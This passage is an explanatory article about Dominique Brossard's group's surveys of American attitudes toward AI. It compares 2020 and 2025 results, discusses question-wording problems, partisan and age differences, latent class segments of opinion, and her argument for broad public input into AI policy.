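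Scientific American's *Academic tone-trolling* (2013) also suggested that participants probably couldn't reply, and that it might matter whether the article's author takes part in the discussion. *The Distorting Prism of Social Media* found that frequent commenters on Facebook had more polarized opinions than other people and used more toxic language. Readers who treat a comment thread as a sample of public opinion will therefore tend to overestimate how angry and divided the public is, and no experiment with comments written by researchers can measure how often they make that mistake. A news site could come closer to measuring it by hiding comments from a random share of its visitors for a few months, moderating them for another share, and then surveying everyone.

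## What has she found and said about public attitudes toward AI?

Most Americans knew little about AI when Brossard's research group first surveyed them about it. Calice, Bao and colleagues (2020), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, reported the results of an online survey of 2,700 adults by the polling company YouGov in February and March 2020. From October 7 to 16, 2025, nearly three years after the release of ChatGPT, the SCI Lab put many of the same questions to 2,519 adults on the online panel Bovitz-Forthright. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) published the results the following June in a report also titled *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Brossard co-wrote both topline reports, which give each survey's main percentages with little statistical modelling.

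The group's current evidence is the 2025 survey, with the 2020 survey as the baseline. Some of the 2020 percentages below combine two or more answer categories.

| Answer | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is mostly or very risky for society | 32.8% ("democratic society") | 48.6% ("society") |
| AI is mostly or very risky for other Americans | 29.4% ("most Americans") | 34.7% ("the average American") |
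| AI is mostly or very risky for you personally | 22.9% | 24.1% |
| AI is at least somewhat beneficial for society | 65.0% ("democratic society") | 75.0% ("society") |
| AI is at least somewhat beneficial for you personally | 59.4% | 68.5% |
| Support for AI research | 53.3% | 61.2% |

Americans seem to have become more worried about AI and more positive about it at the same time. A person can hold both views, for example by expecting AI to improve medicine and also to put people out of work.

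### How far the two surveys can be compared

Chance can't explain most of these differences. If opinion hadn't changed, two simple random samples of this size would rarely differ by more than about 2.6 percentage points. The perceived risk to society rose by 15.8. The researchers also changed the questions, which is a bigger problem. "Democratic society" might make people think of elections and propaganda, while "society" could also include jobs and schools. In 2020 people said whether they supported "research on AI", and in 2025 "research that involves artificial intelligence", which would include a cancer lab that uses AI to read scans.

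The definitions of AI given to respondents changed too. In 2020 respondents read that AI is the ability of computers to do tasks that normally require human intelligence, and that it can do them "without explicit human instructions". The much longer 2025 definition added that AI can learn and can replace humans for many tasks, and it gave examples from music recommendations and self-driving cars to law enforcement and the military. Some of these could make AI seem more useful and others more threatening. YouGov and Bovitz-Forthright also recruit different people, so the figures don't show an exact trend.

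The questions about "you personally" are the best check because their wording hardly changed. The share of people who saw a high personal risk rose by only 1.2 points, which could easily be chance. Either the new wording produced much of the apparent rise in perceived risk to society, or people came to see AI as a bigger problem for the country than for themselves. The second explanation is plausible because people also worry more about AI's effects on overall employment than on their own livelihoods, according to Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*. The rise in perceived benefits seems more reliable because it also appears in the personal question.

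The age pattern is harder to explain by the change in wording. In 2020, 30.9% of 18- to 25-year-olds and 25.4% of 26- to 35-year-olds thought AI was mostly or very risky for democratic society, smaller shares than in the older groups. By 2025 the order had reversed, and the share fell with each older group, from 57.4% among the youngest adults to 44.1% among people aged 65 and over. The share rose about 27 points in each of the two groups under 36 and 11 points in each of the two older groups. To produce this pattern, the new wording would have to have alarmed young people far more than older people, though the two panels might also attract different kinds of young people.

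In 2020, the youngest adults were also the most positive group, with 25.3% expecting AI to be mostly or very beneficial. In 2025, a third of the youngest adults thought it would be mostly or entirely without benefit for society, compared with a quarter of all adults, though neither survey can show why.

### Is AI a partisan issue?

The 2025 survey found almost no difference between the parties in how they saw AI's risks and benefits. In the report's tables, 75.6% of Republicans, 75.5% of Democrats and 74.1% of independents saw at least some benefit for society. The report's summary puts the Republican figure at 84.2%, about ten points above the Democratic one. But 84.2% is the share of Republicans who saw at least some risk, so someone probably copied it into the wrong place.

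In 2020, 71.3% of Democrats and 61.2% of Republicans saw at least some benefit. The gap may have closed because AI became familiar to everyone, but the changes in wording and panel make this comparison less certain too.

In 2025, about 54% of Democrats still supported federal funding for AI research, compared with 44.6% of Republicans. The gap on industry funding was only four points, so part of the disagreement is probably about federal spending rather than AI. The report doesn't show whether the parties differed on AI research itself, because the tables that should break down support for research by party, age, gender, education and income repeat the federal-funding figures.

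Independent research also suggests that AI is less partisan than some other scientific subjects. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists*, based on a national panel of US adults from 2023 to 2025, found that people saw AI scientists more negatively than climate scientists or scientists in general, but that these views were less politicized. The negative views stemmed mainly from a belief that AI science was causing unintended consequences.

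Eom and colleagues' breakdown of research support by attitudes toward science does look sound, and it resembles Brossard's findings on GM crops. They sorted people by an index that combined trust in science, deference to scientists and confidence that science benefits society. Among those with high scores, 74.9% supported research involving AI, against 50.2% of those with low scores. But the two groups had fairly similar views of the risk to society (48.4% and 52.9%). People who think highly of science seem to want the research to go ahead without being much less worried about its risks. Because the index combines deference with trust, it can't show which of them matters more.

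### Generative AI and its mistakes

The 2025 survey also had questions on generative AI, which creates text, images or music after learning patterns from existing data. About 40% of respondents thought it was very or extremely risky for society, and 21.7% thought it was very or extremely beneficial. The risk figure is lower than the one for AI in general, but some of the difference may come from stronger answer labels. The tables label the top two answers "very" and "extremely" for generative AI, and "mostly" and "very" for AI in general.

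Respondents had fairly little trust in generative AI's abilities. Nearly half agreed that it can produce reliable content, but only a quarter thought it can distinguish true from false, and 22.3% thought it can make the right decisions without human supervision. Even so, 65.3% agreed that generative AI systems should be held responsible for the consequences of their decisions. It isn't clear what they meant by this, since a chatbot, unlike a company, can't pay damages.

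More than half of respondents (53.3%) said they had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real, and 74.4% agreed that even a definitive answer might be wrong. Fewer (39.7%) said they knew what people mean when they say AI is "hallucinating", the term for when generative AI presents false or invented information as fact, as it sometimes does. About 18% mistakenly believed that AI will always tell the truth if the prompt is well written, and another 31% neither agreed nor disagreed.

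AI hallucinations may also make people think less of the topic being discussed. Anqi Shao, a doctoral student of Scheufele's who worked in the SCI Lab, randomly assigned people to read AI responses about either the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine or holistic health. UW–Madison Department of Life Sciences Communication's *LSC Researchers Study User Experience and Public Perceptions of AI* (2026) reports that hallucinations lowered people's trust in the AI's performance and worsened their attitudes toward the science topic. If this holds up outside an experiment, a chatbot that invents a fact in favor of vaccines could worsen people's opinion of vaccines.

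### Five kinds of opinion in 2020

The percentages so far treat each answer separately, so they don't show whether the same people saw both risks and benefits. Bao, Krause and colleagues (2022) examined this in *Whose AI?* using the 2020 survey, in which respondents rated the likelihood of ten outcomes on a seven-point scale. Five were benefits, such as improving health or strengthening the economy, and five were risks, such as displacing workers or giving some people too much power.

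The researchers looked for groups with latent class analysis, a method that assumes the population contains several hidden segments, each with its own typical pattern of answers. For five segments, the model has this form:

P(answers) = s₁ × P(answers | segment 1) + … + s₅ × P(answers | segment 5)

Here s₁ is the share of the population in segment 1, and so on. The method treats answers within a segment as independent, so the probability of a set of answers is the product of the probabilities of the individual answers. A computer searches for the shares and probabilities that best fit the data. Researchers usually repeat this with different numbers of segments and choose a solution that fits well without being needlessly complicated.

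In a made-up example with two segments, 60% of people are pessimists and 40% are optimists. Pessimists have an 80% chance of saying that AI will threaten liberty and a 70% chance of saying it won't improve health. For optimists, the chances are 50% and 10%. Someone who gives both answers is a pessimist with probability (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1), or about 94%. Each person's segment is therefore an estimate, and some people fall between segments.

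Bao and colleagues found five segments. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, give their sizes:

| Segment | Share | View of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 33.3% | Risks outweigh benefits |
| Ambivalent | 28.5% | High risks and high benefits |
| Tepid | 24.0% | Slightly more benefits than risks |
| Ambiguous | 7.5% | Moderate risks and benefits |
| Indifferent | 6.6% | Low risks and low benefits |

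No segment saw high benefits and low risks. Averaging the responses would have combined the ambivalent and the indifferent. Both groups see risks and benefits as roughly balanced, but they would probably react very differently to news about AI.

Luye Bao then applied the method to AI researchers in a dissertation that Brossard supervised, *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Bao emailed 29,655 US-based researchers who had published on AI, and 8% completed enough of the survey to count. Among the 2,199 whose answers Bao analyzed, 23% belonged to a supportive segment that saw high benefits and low risks. The largest segment, at 41%, was ambivalent.

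The researchers expected far more benefits than the public had. On the seven-point scale, they rated the likelihood that AI would improve health at 5.3 on average, compared with the public's 4.0. But the two groups rated the risks about the same, with averages of 5.0 and 5.1 for displacing workers. This is a problem for the deficit model, because ignorance alone can't explain the public's concern about those risks if experts share it. The surveys were two years apart, though, and researchers who answer a long questionnaire on AI's social effects may worry about them more than most researchers do.

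The 2020 segments predate ChatGPT, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Rafe and colleagues ran a similar analysis on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,255 Americans from August 2024 and found four segments, the largest of which they called "concerned pragmatists". They noted that no segment was purely positive, but most of their nine questions were about risk and so were poorly suited to finding enthusiasts. Also, 26 of the 36 pairs of questions violated the assumption that answers are independent within a segment. Their result is better evidence that Americans hold several kinds of opinion on AI than it is for any particular number of kinds.

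### What other surveys found

With Todd Newman and Scheufele, Brossard also helped review other people's polls. In *Societal guardrails for AI?*, Eom, Newman and colleagues (2024) looked for common trends in fifteen surveys conducted in the United States over four years. The review found that the public was divided over AI's applications but generally favored more regulation and government oversight. People welcomed some uses, such as screening for skin cancer, but most wanted developers and officials to deal with problems like racial bias before AI was widely used.

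Looking across many polls makes the conclusion less likely to depend on one oddly worded question. Wording is still a problem, because polls taken at different times with different questions can't be averaged into one reliable number. The finding that opinion depends on the application also suggests that asking about "AI" in general is a rather crude measure, since two people who both call AI risky might have different uses in mind, such as facial recognition and homework.

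### Who should have a say?

Brossard's most direct public argument about AI is that decisions about its use need a broad public debate because they depend on values and fairness. In *Experts alone can't handle AI*, Scheufele, Brossard and Newman (2023) wrote that September that technical experts can help explain what AI can do, but that societies more urgently need to decide what it should be used for. Senator Chuck Schumer was about to hold a forum on AI with technology leaders including Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, and Brossard and her colleagues thought such small groups would overlook consequences that matter to everyone else.

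Their historical example was the Asilomar conference in California, where scientists and policymakers met almost 50 years earlier to discuss moving genes between organisms, with little public input. Scheufele and colleagues suggested that wider participation would have put cost and access on the agenda, and might have kept today's gene-editing treatments for sickle cell disease from being so unaffordable. This seems a stretch, because drug prices depend on patents, insurance and manufacturing costs, which a more inclusive meeting in the 1970s might not have changed. But the example does show that a panel of scientists can leave out a question patients would have asked.

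They also drew on their group's surveys. In the 2022 survey of AI researchers, 90.3% expected unintended consequences from AI applications, and 75.9% didn't think society was prepared for AI's potential effects. In the 2020 public survey, 64.6% agreed that the public should have a say in how society applies science and technology, and fewer than one in ten mostly or very much trusted Congress or Facebook to keep society's interests in mind as AI developed. The article describes a public "hunger" to take part, which is a strong word for agreement with a survey statement about science and technology in general. Agreeing with a statement takes little effort, so it is weaker evidence of hunger than giving up a weekend to discuss AI policy would be.

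One objection is that the public knows too little about AI for its opinions to be much use. The 2020 survey gives this some support. Respondents got about four of nine factual questions right on average, and fewer than 15% considered themselves mostly or very informed about the science behind AI, its uses, its regulation or its impacts. *What governs attitudes towards AI* suggests that opinion may change rapidly as people learn more about the technology. A policy based on one year's poll could be out of step with the public a few years later, as the change in young adults' answers between 2020 and 2025 suggests.

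People who knew more about AI weren't much less worried about it. In 2020, 36.0% of those who did best on the factual questions considered AI mostly or very risky for democratic society, compared with 29.7% of those who did worst. People don't need to know how a neural network works to have a useful opinion on whether an employer should use one to reject job applicants. By 2025, many had also experienced AI's mistakes themselves.

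Public engagement means more than polling. A poll records what people think when asked, whereas a public forum lets them hear evidence, question experts and argue with each other before reaching a view. Surveys can help organizers decide whom to invite. Bao and colleagues proposed seeking input from segments of the public with different levels of support for AI, which would keep a forum from filling with either enthusiasts or opponents.

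This answers the objection in principle, but the 2023 article doesn't explain how the forums would work, who would choose the participants or what officials would have to do with the results. Discussion can also divide people further, as balanced information did in the nanotechnology experiment by Kahan and colleagues. Public deliberation is also slow, and the article warns that AI's dilemmas are arriving faster than democracies can work through them.

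When the 2025 survey asked people to divide up the focus of future debate about AI policy, they gave 57% to science and 42% to the public's values. The public may therefore want values to have a large role in the debate without dominating it. Brossard has kept pressing for values to have a large role, saying in March 2026 that people need to "have conversations about what values matter to us" and about how to use AI's potential.

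Brossard doesn't appear to have commented publicly on AI alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) or taken a position on catastrophic risk, apart from a passing remark in the 2023 article that AI "might not wipe out humanity anytime soon".

### Scientists who use AI

Brossard's newer work on AI also covers scientists' own use of it. She told the Morgridge Institute in 2026 that scientists are curious and "tend to just dive in, and they may not know what they're doing." The institute cites a study in *The Lancet* that found AI-fabricated references in about one in 2,800 scientific papers in 2023 and one in 277 in the first two months of 2026. The SCI Lab is studying hallucinations in AI answers to scientific questions.

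The survey of biomedical researchers that she is preparing with Ron Stewart should show more about how scientists use these tools. Its questionnaire will divide research into stages, from generating ideas to conducting experiments. This is more useful than asking only whether scientists use AI, because using a chatbot to edit a paragraph is very different from using it to choose the next experiment.

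The team plans to pick about a dozen of the most rigorous biomedical journals and search the citation index Web of Science for authors who clearly use AI in their work. It will also select other scientists at random. Including known users ensures that there are enough of them to study, but the team will have to separate or weight the two groups when it estimates how common AI use is among biomedical researchers, or the estimate will be too high. The survey can identify researchers who use AI without mentioning it in their papers only if they are in the random group and admit to using it.
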